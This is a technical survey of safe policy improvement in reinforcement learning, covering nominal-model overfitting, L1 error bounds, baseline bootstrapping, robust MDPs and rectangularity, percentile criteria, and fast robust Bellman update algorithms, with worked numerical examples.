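# Safe Policy Improvement with Robust MDPs, Baseline Regret and Uncertainty Penalties

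## Improving on an existing policy from a fixed dataset

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to maximise reward. An organisation already uses a decision rule, called the baseline policy, and has a log of what happened under it. The organisation wants to use only this log to find a new policy that earns more reward and has a high probability of doing at least as well as the baseline.

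The problem arises wherever trial and error is too risky. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow) lists online marketing, inventory control, health informatics and finance, where managers usually refuse to deploy an untested policy without some guarantee about how it compares with the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) adds crop management and clinical tests, where it can take several years to judge a treatment, so a bad update may stay in use for a long time.

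### Policies and returns

The environment is usually described as a finite Markov decision process (MDP), with a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward R(s,a) between −R_max and R_max, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a starting state s₀. At each step the decision-maker observes the state s, takes an action a, receives R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

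A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, written π(a|s). Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π, P) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and no return can exceed R_max/(1−γ) = 20 R_max in absolute value. The second argument of J, the transition probabilities, matters throughout because a policy's return depends on them and the true ones, P*, are unknown.

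The value function V(s) is the return that π would collect if it started in s instead of s₀, so that J(π, P) = V(s₀). The action value Q(s,a) is the return from taking a once in s and following π afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Dynamic programming solves such equations by applying them repeatedly until the values stop changing. If P is known, it also finds a policy with the highest possible return.

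### The dataset and the nominal model

The dataset is a list of observed transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Normally the baseline policy π_B generated it. Let N(s,a) be the number of times the pair (s,a) occurs in the list, and N(s,a,s′) the number of times that s′ followed. The nominal model P̂ takes the observed frequencies as probabilities:

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

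Petrik and colleagues treat the rewards as known and say that extending their approach to estimated rewards is straightforward, while Laroche and colleagues estimate the rewards by averaging. If a state-action pair has no visits, the fraction is undefined and needs a convention. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, disable the action in that state of the nominal model.

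### What counts as a safe improvement

In the strictest sense a policy π is safe if it does at least as well as the baseline in the real environment:

J(π, P*) ≥ J(π_B, P*)

This is the definition that Petrik and colleagues use. A finite dataset can rarely establish it with certainty for any policy other than the baseline itself, since a sufficiently unlucky sample could always have misrepresented P*. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, therefore state the problem with two tolerances, a slack ζ and a failure probability δ:

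Pr( J(π, P*) ≥ J(π_B, P*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Setting ζ = 0 recovers the strict condition, but with high probability instead of certainty. When ζ > 0, the new policy may be slightly worse than the old one, so the term "improvement" is somewhat loose. An organisation that updates its policy ten times could lose up to ζ each time.

The probability can be taken over datasets or over environments. In the first reading, the environment is fixed and the dataset is random, so at most a fraction δ of datasets would lead the method to an unsafe policy. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the dataset is fixed and the probability describes the remaining uncertainty about the environment given that dataset. The error bound derived below supports the first reading because it concerns random samples from a fixed distribution.

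Either way, a method that always outputs π_B satisfies the condition, so a useful method needs an objective as well as this safety constraint. One natural choice, which Laroche and colleagues adopt, is to maximise the return in the nominal model, J(π, P̂), among policies whose return is at most ζ below the baseline's in every model that is plausible given the data.

### Why the best policy in the nominal model is unsafe

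The simplest method omits the constraint and solves for the best policy as if P̂ were P*. A small example shows what goes wrong.

In a simple example, each episode consists of a single decision, so discounting plays no part. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The usual action succeeds with probability 0.6, and each of ten other actions succeeds with probability 0.3. The baseline takes the usual action 90% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, for an expected return of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. In 200 episodes, the baseline tries each rare action about twice. We assume that it tries each exactly twice and that the observed success rate of the usual action is exactly 0.6.

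A rare action now looks better than the usual one only if both of its trials succeeded, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. There are ten rare actions, so the probability that this happens for at least one of them is 1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 0.61. In 61% of datasets, the best policy in the nominal model therefore always takes an action whose estimated return is 1 but whose true return is 0.3. Averaged over datasets, the true return of the chosen policy is 0.42, below the baseline's 0.57.

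| Episodes | Visits to each rare action | Chance that the nominal optimum is a rare action | Mean true return of the nominal optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 61% | 0.42 |
| 400 | 4 | 58% | 0.43 |
| 800 | 8 | 45% | 0.47 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 7% | 0.58 |

Doubling the data from 200 to 400 episodes hardly helps, because three successes out of four are now enough to mislead. The nominal optimum beats the baseline on average only in the last row, and even there 7% of datasets lead to a policy with about half the baseline's return.

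Taking the maximum over many noisy estimates favours those with the largest upward errors, even though each estimate is unbiased. The largest errors occur where there is the least data. In a problem with many states, the Bellman equation also passes an inflated value back to every state-action pair that leads to the overestimated one.

Laroche and colleagues observed this on a 5 × 5 grid with four moves. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05 and to each side with probability 0.10. Their baseline had a return of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the best policy. Over 100,000 repetitions, optimising the nominal model improved on the baseline on average, though not steadily as the dataset grew. The worst 1% of runs were poor, sometimes even with very large datasets. They attributed this to the baseline taking some actions so rarely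 that even a large dataset contains certain state-action pairs only once or twice.

A second experiment supports their explanation. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy instead, the irregular behaviour disappeared, and plain optimisation became safe at 100 trajectories. This is awkward in practice because a competent baseline leaves most alternatives untried.

### How far the estimate can be from the truth

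To be cautious in the right places, a method needs an estimate of how wrong P̂ might be at each state-action pair. This error is usually measured by the L1 distance, the sum over next states of |P̂(s′|s,a) − P*(s′|s,a)|. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no outcome in common. Half of it is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions.

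Weissman and others proved the standard inequality for this distance in 2003, and Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate it. In its simplest form, for n independent draws from a distribution over k outcomes, it reads

Pr( ‖P̂ − P*‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−nε²/2)

The factor in front comes from summing over sets of outcomes. If the L1 distance is at least ε, then the observed frequency of some set of outcomes exceeds its true probability by at least ε/2. For any one set, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its mean, limits the chance of this to exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^k sets of outcomes, but the empty set and the full set can never be in error, so summing the bound over the other 2^k − 2 sets gives the result.

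Petrik and colleagues turn this into an error bound for the whole model. With |S| possible next states, they choose ε so that the chance of a larger error at any one pair is at most δ/(|S||A|). There are |S||A| pairs, so the chance of a larger error at any of them is at most δ. Solving 2^|S| · exp(−N(s,a)ε²/2) = δ/(|S||A|) for ε gives

e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · log( |S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true transition probabilities lie within e(s,a) of the nominal ones at every pair simultaneously. The proof assumes N(s,a) independent draws at each pair. In a log of trajectories the counts are themselves random, which the proof leaves aside.

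For a problem the size of the grid, with 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 24.93 and the bound becomes 7.06/√N(s,a). No L1 distance between distributions exceeds 2, so the bound is vacuous until 13 visits to the pair. It falls to 1.00 at 50 visits and 0.71 at 100. At 0.71, an event with an estimated probability of 50% could still have a true probability anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes almost 5,000 visits.

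In the middle of the grid a move has only four possible outcomes, and with 100 visits the typical L1 error, by the normal approximation, is about 0.10, a seventh of the bound. Part of the gap comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for all pairs at high confidence, but the confidence level has a fairly small effect, since making δ ten times smaller raises the constant only from 7.06 to 7.38. Most of the logarithm comes from 2^|S|, which allows for a jump from any square to any other. If the four possible outcomes were known in advance, the constant would fall to 4.55. Wienhöft and colleagues make the same observation about the exponent. They split each transition into a series of two-way branches and obtain guarantees whose data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself.

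Sharper inequalities also help. Mardia and colleagues improve on the 2003 result when the number of outcomes is comparable to the number of samples. For the grid-sized problem above, their bound becomes informative at 9 visits instead of 13, but it is still uninformative for a state-action pair with only one or two visits.

The nominal optimum can still be safe if the error bound e(s,a) is small enough for every state-action pair. Petrik and colleagues prove that its return falls short of the best possible return by at most 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times the largest e(s,a). Two returns can never differ by more than 2R_max/(1−γ), so this guarantee is uninformative unless the largest error is below (1−γ)/γ. With γ = 0.95, that threshold is 0.053, which requires about 18,000 visits to each of the 100 pairs. Because the guarantee depends on the largest error, one pair with too few visits is enough to void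 it, however much data the others have.

### Baseline bootstrapping, and two ways to be cautious

Baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, removes the demand that every pair have enough data. It fixes a count threshold N_∧ and optimises on the nominal model under one restriction: at every pair with fewer than N_∧ visits, the new policy must take the action with exactly the baseline's probability. The rest of the probability in each state is free to go to the best of the well-observed actions. In their worked example, four actions have estimated values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and baseline probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data are scarce for actions one and four. The new probabilities are 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. Action four keeps its 0.2 and gains nothing, even though its estimate is the highest, because that estimate may be luck. If the baseline collected the data,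 the result is safe up to a slack ζ with probability 1 − δ when

N_∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ )

where V_max is an upper limit on the absolute value of any return and the additional 2 in the logarithm makes room for errors in the estimated rewards. This count is usually far too large for real datasets, so in practice, as Engelen and colleagues note, people tend to pick N_∧ by hand.

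In the one-decision example, with a threshold above 16, the rule keeps each rare action at 1% and the usual action at 90%, so it returns the baseline unchanged in every row of the table. This avoids the disaster but misses the improvement from 0.57 to 0.60 that dropping the rare actions would bring. Laroche and colleagues also propose a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely observed action but never raise it. This variant could make the improvement, but it lacks the proof of safety.

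*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how they handle uncertainty. Some, such as SPIBB, restrict the set of allowed policies and leave the value estimates unchanged. Others allow all policies but lower the estimated values of uncertain actions, so that ordinary optimisation tends to avoid them. A blunt example is R-MIN, which the paper derives by inverting a known exploration algorithm. R-MIN gives any state-action pair with no more than N_∧ visits the lowest value that any MDP with those rewards could produce.

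The difference matters in practice even when both kinds of method use the same counts and threshold. In the one-decision example, R-MIN gives every rare action the lowest value, so the new policy always takes the usual action and the return rises to 0.60. But if the baseline performs well because of an action that appears only a few times in the log, lowering that action's value steers the new policy away from it and may make the policy perform worse than the baseline. SPIBB instead keeps the action at its old probability.

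Most alternatives to SPIBB adjust the value estimates. Robust MDPs evaluate each policy under the worst model compatible with the data, reward-adjusted MDPs subtract a penalty from the reward that shrinks as the visit count grows, and uncertainty propagation computes a variance for each action value and subtracts a multiple of its square root. Minimising the worst-case regret against the baseline fits this description less clearly. It also takes the worst case over models, but it compares the new policy and the baseline under the same model, so an error that affects both equally cancels out.

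## Sets of plausible models and what makes them tractable

The models that respect the error bound e(s,a) at every state-action pair together form the uncertainty set

U = { P : ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ e(s,a) for every s and a }

At each state-action pair (s,a), the allowed distributions are all probability distributions within a given L1 distance of P̂(·|s,a). When that distance is the error bound derived earlier, U contains the true model P* with probability at least 1 − δ.

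A robust MDP keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP but puts U in place of a single model. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P)

This is usually described as a game. In *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the decision-maker commits to a policy, then an adversary called nature observes it and picks the model in U with the lowest return. If P* is in U, the policy's true return cannot be below the minimum over U, so the game gives a lower bound even though the real environment does not react to the policy.

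Iyengar developed this theory at about the same time as Nilim and El Ghaoui, whose paper is *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (2005). Iyengar credits them with first showing how to solve the problem efficiently for sets built from confidence regions, and adds a proof that the method computes the worst-case return. The proof depends on rectangularity, which restricts how the transition probabilities at different states and actions can depend on each other.

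### A machine with two states

A small example shows what rectangularity means. Each day a machine is either working or broken, and it earns 1 if it is working. In both states the operator chooses between two maintenance routines. Under the nominal model, the machine works the next day with probability 0.5, whatever its current state and whichever routine the operator chooses. The machine starts working and γ = 0.9, so every policy has an expected return of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

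Now suppose nature has an allowance of 0.2 for lowering these probabilities. Lowering one of them by 0.2 is an L1 change of 0.4, since the other outcome becomes 0.2 more likely.

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the probability for each of the four state-action pairs can vary independently of the others. In the worst case, every probability falls to 0.3 and the return falls to 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, whatever the operator does. The set U defined by the error bounds e(s,a) is (s,a)-rectangular.

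In an s-rectangular set, which Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) introduced, nature chooses independently for each state but not for each action. Here it has one allowance per state to divide between the two routines. If the operator always uses the same routine, nature uses the whole allowance on it and the return is again 3.7. If the operator tosses a fair coin every day, any division of the allowance lowers the average probability by 0.1, to 0.4, and the return is 4.6. The best policy must therefore randomise. Randomising helps because nature knows the policy but does not know how the coin will land. No policy can guarantee more than 4.6, because nature can lower the probability for both routines to 0.4.

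In a non-rectangular set, nature's choices in different states can also depend on each other. Suppose nature has a single allowance of 0.2 for the whole model, so making breakdowns more likely leaves less of it for making repairs less likely. The coin-tossing policy then has a worst-case return of 5.05, compared with 4.51 for using a single routine throughout.

| Nature's allowance of 0.2 applies to | Type of set | Worst-case return, one routine | Worst-case return, coin toss |
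|---|---|---|---|
| each state-action pair | (s,a)-rectangular | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| each state | s-rectangular | 3.70 | 4.60 |
| the whole model | non-rectangular | 4.51 | 5.05 |

The (s,a)-rectangular set is the most pessimistic because it allows every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once. If the four estimates had independent errors, and each had a 5% chance of being at least 0.2 too high, the chance of all four being that high would be about six in a million.

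### The robust Bellman update

Rectangular sets are popular despite this pessimism because dynamic programming works on them. Iyengar's argument splits the return into the first reward and everything that follows. Nature has to choose a distribution p over next states for the current pair, and a model for the rest of the process. If the set is rectangular, the choice of p does not restrict the later choices. Nature can therefore find the worst continuation from each possible next state first, and then choose p given those values. This turns one minimisation over the whole model into a sequence of small ones:

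V(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where U(s,a) is the set of allowed distributions at the pair. This is the robust Bellman equation, and computing the right-hand side once for every state is a robust Bellman update. For the machine with the (s,a)-rectangular set, the solution is 3.7 when working and 2.7 when broken. As a check, 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 3.7 + 0.7 × 2.7) = 3.7.

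In the argument, nature may choose a new p each time the process returns to the same pair, while the real environment keeps the same probabilities. This extra freedom makes no difference with discounting over an unlimited horizon, because the values V are the same at every visit, so the same p remains the worst.

The equation also shows when randomising is useless. If a policy takes action a with probability π(a|s) and the set is (s,a)-rectangular, nature minimises the value of each action separately. The result is an average of the actions' worst-case values, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. In an s-rectangular set, nature must choose one set of distributions P_s(·|a) for all the actions in the state together:

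V(s) = max_{π(·|s)} min_{P_s ∈ U(s)} Σ_a π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P_s(s′|a) V(s′) ]

The model that is worst for the average need not be worst for each action, and this is what the coin toss exploits.

Repeated updates converge because each one brings any two value functions closer together. Take V and V′ that differ by at most d in every state, and let p be nature's worst choice against V′. Under the same p, the expected next value is at most d higher with V than with V′. Nature's worst choice against V can only lower it further, so the minimum for V is at most d above the minimum for V′. The same argument with V and V′ exchanged gives the other direction. Discounting multiplies the difference by γ, and taking the best action in each state cannot increase it. Writing T for the update,

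max_s |(TV)(s) − (TV′)(s)| ≤ γ · max_s |V(s) − V′(s)|

This property, called contraction, implies that the robust Bellman equation has exactly one solution and that updates converge to it from any starting values. With γ = 0.9, the error shrinks by a factor of 100 in 44 updates, as in an ordinary MDP, but each update takes more computation because of the inner minimisation.

### What happens without rectangularity

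The same procedure gives the wrong answer for a non-rectangular set. For the machine with a single allowance for the whole model, under the coin-tossing policy, the update uses the full allowance in the working state and again in the broken state. The result is 4.60, the value for the s-rectangular set, instead of the correct 5.05. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is no tighter than the one from the larger s-rectangular set.

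Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) prove in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, among convex and compact sets of models, only s-rectangular ones let dynamic programming find the worst-case return of every policy, whatever the rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. In the proof, suitable rewards can make the update in each state select any extreme point of the choices available there. If dynamic programming always gives the correct return, every combination of these selections must belong to the set, so the set is a product of independent choices.

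For an arbitrary uncertainty set, deciding whether the worst-case return of a fixed policy reaches a given threshold is NP-hard, a result that Grand-Clément and colleagues trace to Wiesemann and colleagues, among others. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also yield one for a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. The problem is hard because the return multiplies the transition probabilities of successive steps, so it is not a linear function of the model. In a rectangular set, the worst-case probabilities can be chosen one state at a time, but in a general set they must be chosen jointly across states. The best policy for a general set may also depend on the history of the process, not only on the current state.

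Dynamic programming also gives the right worst case for some sets that are not rectangular, when rewards depend only on the state and action, as they do here, and not on the next state. Suppose the quality of one batch of spare parts determines how well both routines work in both states, so that all four probabilities equal the same unknown number between 0.3 and 0.7. This set is not rectangular, but dynamic programming still works because the lowest value, 0.3, is the worst one in every state. Grand-Clément and colleagues identify a family of such sets, including models in which a few common factors drive all the transitions.

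However, the worst-case return for the spare-parts set is 3.7, the same as for the (s,a)-rectangular set. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, for every set in the family where dynamic programming is valid, the worst-case return equals that of the smallest s-rectangular set containing it. Modelling the dependence between states may be more realistic, but it does not make the worst case less pessimistic as long as dynamic programming remains valid.

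This matters for learning from data because the sets that make the best statistical use of limited data are often not rectangular, as Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) point out in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*. They replace dynamic programming with gradient methods and use random noise in the search for the worst model. Since the general problem is provably intractable, such methods cannot be fast on every instance.

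### The percentile criterion

So far the uncertainty set has been given. In safe policy improvement, someone has to construct it from the data, and the right construction depends on what guarantee the organisation wants. A natural request is for the policy with the highest return that it can promise with probability 1 − δ. In the Bayesian version, the unknown model P̃ follows a posterior distribution, which describes what the data and any prior knowledge imply about it. The problem is then

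maximise y over policies π and numbers y, subject to Pr( J(π, P̃) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010. With δ = 0.05, a policy's score is the 5th percentile of its return over the plausible models, while δ = 0.5 would give the median. If the optimal y is too low, the organisation knows that it should collect more data before changing anything.

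Delage and Mannor showed that optimising this criterion is NP-hard, as Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, note. A robust MDP provides a tractable substitute. If U contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability

min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P) ≤ J(π, P*) for every policy π

because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members. The inequality holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for whichever policy the robust MDP selects. If U is rectangular as well, dynamic programming can find that policy.

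The robust MDP is a conservative substitute for the percentile criterion because it reverses the order of two steps. The percentile criterion discards the worst 5% of each policy's return distribution. The robust MDP discards 5% of the models before evaluating any policy, then evaluates each policy on the worst remaining model. For a given policy, many of the discarded models may have good returns, while some with poor returns remain in the set.

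### Why confidence regions are larger than necessary

In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) give two reasons why a 95% guarantee does not require a set that contains the true model with 95% probability. Such a set protects the lower bound for every possible value function, although the robust Bellman update uses only one. It also gives a valid bound for every policy, although the organisation will deploy only one.

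The cost of the first kind of protection can be worked out from the error bound. In an L1 ball of radius e(s,a), nature can at most move a probability of e(s,a)/2 from the best next state to the worst. This lowers the expected next value by e(s,a)/2 times the range of V, which is

√( log( |S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) / (2N(s,a)) )

times the range. Suppose instead that V were known before anyone collected the data. The expected next value would then be the mean of a single quantity, and Hoeffding's inequality would give the same expression without the factor 2^|S|. For the 25-state grid, the logarithm falls from 24.93 to 7.60. The ball's allowance is thus 1.8 times as large as necessary, and the method needs 3.3 times as much data to reach the same precision. With 1,000 states the allowance is 7.9 times as large and the data requirement 62 times.

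Even partial knowledge of V tightens the error bound. Petrik and Russell show that knowing the order of the states from best to worst allows a factor of |S| to replace 2^|S|. For the grid, this reduces the bound from 7.06/√N(s,a) to 4.65/√N(s,a).

In practice, we compute V from the same data by solving the robust MDP. If the probability is taken over datasets, V varies with the dataset and may be unusually high where the estimates are too optimistic, so the bound for a fixed V does not apply. The Bayesian reading avoids this problem. The dataset is fixed, so the value function computed from it is also fixed, and only the true model is random.

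### Sets built from a posterior distribution

Petrik and Russell use this to construct two kinds of Bayesian set. Both require a prior over transition probabilities and a way to sample from the posterior.

The simpler one, a credible region, is again an L1 ball at each state-action pair, but it is centred on the posterior mean, and its radius is just large enough that at most a fraction δ/(|S||A|) of the samples fall outside. This ball can be much smaller than the one given by the general-purpose inequality, particularly when the prior contains real knowledge about the problem. However, it is still a confidence region, so it gives more protection than necessary.

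The second method, called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), drops the requirement that the set contain the true transition probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a state-action pair has three possible next states, which the data show 3, 2 and 5 times. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over probability vectors, with mean probabilities 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. Suppose that the third state is worth 1 and the others 0. Then only the third probability affects the expected value, and the posterior gives a 90% chance that it is above 0.288. A set containing a single distribution that gives the third state a probability of 0.288 therefore produces a valid 90% lower bound on the expected value, although the true distribution is almost certainly different.

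With many states, the method has to find the right value function as it goes along:

1. It starts with one candidate value function and computes from the posterior samples, at each pair, a lower bound on the expected next value.
2. It constructs the smallest L1 ball at each pair that contains, for every candidate so far, at least one distribution at or below the corresponding bound.
3. It solves the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new value function.
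4. If the balls are also large enough for the new value function, it stops. Otherwise it adds this function to the candidates and returns to the second step.

The loop may never end, in which case the method can fall back on credible regions wherever the test fails.

Petrik and Russell first tested the methods on a single transition to one of five states with known values from 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets and a target of 95% confidence. An ideal method would produce a bound above the true return in 5% of cases. RSVF did so in 5%, while credible regions and the sets based on Hoeffding's inequality did so in none, even after the Hoeffding sets were made smaller by treating transitions absent from the data as impossible.

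On complete MDPs, every robust method was too cautious. In RiverSwim, a standard six-state test problem, RSVF gave clearly tighter bounds than credible regions, which with an uninformative prior were only slightly better than the Hoeffding sets. But none of the three produced a violation in 100 repetitions, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%, still below the 5% that the target allows. They also produced no violations in a model of a growing animal population, where the confidence target was 90%. Even RSVF remains cautious because it divides δ among all state-action pairs and because rectangularity allows the worst case at every pair simultaneously.

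### Changing the shape of the set

Another way to reduce conservatism is to keep the requirement that the set contain the truth and change its shape. An ordinary L1 ball treats all next states alike. If two next states are equally valuable, though, an error that moves probability from one to the other does no harm, and there is no need to keep that error small. Behzadian and colleagues therefore use a weighted distance,

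Σ_s′ w(s′) |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ

where p̄ is the posterior mean. A high weight on a state makes it expensive for nature to change that state's probability.

Their analysis shows that the guarantee from the robust MDP falls short of the best possible percentile guarantee by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest span of the set at any state-action pair. The span is the largest difference in expected next value between any two distributions in the set. The bound does not depend on the set's volume, so a set can be large as long as it is narrow in the direction that affects the return.

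The algorithm first solves the MDP with the mean model to get approximate values. It then chooses weights that minimize an upper bound on the span. Finally, it recomputes ψ so that the reshaped set again contains the true model with the required probability. Without this last step, the new weights could shrink the set and invalidate the guarantee.

Their illustration has one action and three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The mean probabilities are roughly 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the required confidence is 80%. With equal weights, most of the set covers shifts of probability between the first two outcomes, which do not change the expected reward. Behzadian and colleagues report a guaranteed return of −0.06 with equal weights and 0.16 with weights in the ratio 1:1:4. The second figure must be slightly too high, because no valid guarantee can exceed the 20th percentile of the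 return under their posterior distribution, which is 0.153. The example is therefore better evidence that unequal weights improve the guarantee than of how much they improve it.

The experiments cover five larger problems with δ = 0.05. The table shows how far the guaranteed return falls below the best return in the mean model, as a fraction of that best return's absolute value. All figures are for L1 sets.

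| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised weights | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory management | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

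In the Bayesian setting, optimising the weights reduces the shortfall by a geometric mean factor of 2.8, with large gains on every problem except inventory management. In the frequentist setting, which has no prior and takes the probability over datasets, the average factor is 1.6. Most of that improvement comes from the machine replacement problem, and on three of the five problems the improvement is at most 6%. The frequentist proof also assumes that the weights do not depend on the data used to set ψ, so an organisation that wants the full guarantee has to set aside part of its log to choose them.

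## Computing worst-case returns quickly

A robust Bellman update requires one minimisation for each state-action pair, or 100 for the 25-state grid. With γ = 0.95, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 90 updates, or 9,000 minimisations. Larger problems need millions, so the speed of each minimisation largely determines how large a robust MDP an organisation can solve.

### The linear program

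For an L1 ball, the minimisation is a linear program, which means that it minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Absolute values are not linear, so the program needs an extra variable l(s′) for each next state, at least as large as the change in that state's probability:

minimise Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′)

subject to −l(s′) ≤ p(s′) − P̂(s′|s,a) ≤ l(s′), Σ_s′ l(s′) ≤ e(s,a), Σ_s′ p(s′) = 1 and p(s′) ≥ 0

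Any general solver can compute worst-case returns. But Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) point out in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* that the running time can grow with the cube of the number of states, which they consider prohibitive even for problems with a few hundred states. An ordinary Bellman update, by contrast, needs only a weighted sum over next states.

### Sorting the next states

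For an unweighted L1 ball, the worst distribution shifts as much probability as the radius allows from the highest-value states to the lowest-value state. Suppose the next-state values are (10, 4, 0), the nominal probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the radius is 0.4. The nominal expected value is 6.2. The total probability shifted can be at most half the radius, which is 0.2. Shifting it from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 10 per unit of probability. The worst distribution is therefore (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and its expected value is 4.2.

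The general procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the next states by V.
2. Add e(s,a)/2 to the probability of the worst state, or less if that would take it above 1.
3. Remove the same amount from the best state. If its probability reaches zero, continue with the next best.

With a radius of 1.2 in the example, nature moves 0.6 of the probability to the third state, taking all 0.5 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. The resulting distribution is (0, 0.2, 0.8), with an expected value of 0.8.

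Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that no other distribution in the ball does worse. Their proof rewrites the expected value using the gaps between successive next-state values. In the example,

expected value = 10 − 4 × p(worst state) − 6 × p(worst two states)

Within an L1 ball of radius 0.4, the probability of any group of states can rise by at most 0.2. The two probabilities are therefore at most 0.4 and 0.7, and the distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) reaches both limits.

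The order of the states depends only on V, so they need to be sorted only once per update. Each state-action pair then takes time proportional to |S|, for a total of O(|S|²|A|). An ordinary Bellman update takes the same order of time when every state can transition to every other.

Sorting also works for L∞ balls, which limit the change in each probability separately. One pointer starts at the worst state and another at the best. The algorithm moves probability from the best state to the worst until one of them reaches its limit, then moves that state's pointer to the next state. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time for n next states as O(n log n), compared with O(n^3.5 L) for a general linear program whose numbers take L bits.

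L1 and L∞ balls produce different worst cases. For example, four equally likely states with values 10, 8, 4 and 0 have an expected value of 5.5. If each probability can change by at most 0.1, as in an L∞ ball of radius 0.1, nature does the most damage by lowering the probabilities of the two best states by 0.1 each and raising those of the two worst by the same amount. The expected value falls to 4.1. An L1 ball needs a radius of 0.4 to contain this distribution, but that radius also lets nature move 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst, which reduces the expected value to 3.5.

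### Why weights break the simple ordering

The weighted L1 sets of Behzadian and colleagues can give higher guaranteed returns, but they are harder to compute with. Moving a unit of probability from state i to state j now uses w(i) + w(j) of nature's budget, the radius ψ of the weighted ball. Nature therefore looks for the largest reduction per unit of budget:

(V(i) − V(j)) / (w(i) + w(j))

If the three states in the example have weights (1, 1, 4), moving probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 10/5 = 2 per unit of budget, while moving it to the middle state lowers the expected value by 6/2 = 3. With a budget of 0.4, nature therefore moves 0.2 to the middle state, and the expected value falls to 5.0. The same budget would move only 0.08 to the worst state, and the expected value would be 5.4.

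With a larger budget, the middle state first gains probability and later loses it. Sorting the states by V does not capture this.

### Following the solution as the budget grows

Ho and colleagues solve the weighted problem with a homotopy method, which starts from an easy version of a problem and follows the solution as a parameter changes. The parameter here is the budget, and the problem is easy when the budget is zero because P̂ is then the only allowed distribution.

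The method relies on a fact about the corner solutions of the linear program. At any corner, at most two probabilities differ from both zero and their nominal value. Between one corner and the next, then, only two probabilities change: a donor loses what a receiver gains. The method goes as follows:

1. For every possible donor i and receiver j, compute the reduction in expected value per unit of budget. If the donor is above its nominal probability, moving the excess away refunds part of the budget, so the denominator becomes w(j) − w(i).
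2. Sort these moves from the largest reduction to the smallest.
3. Make the first feasible move until the donor reaches zero or, if it was above its nominal probability, returns to it. Record the budget used and the expected value.
4. Continue down the list until the budget runs out or no move lowers the expected value.

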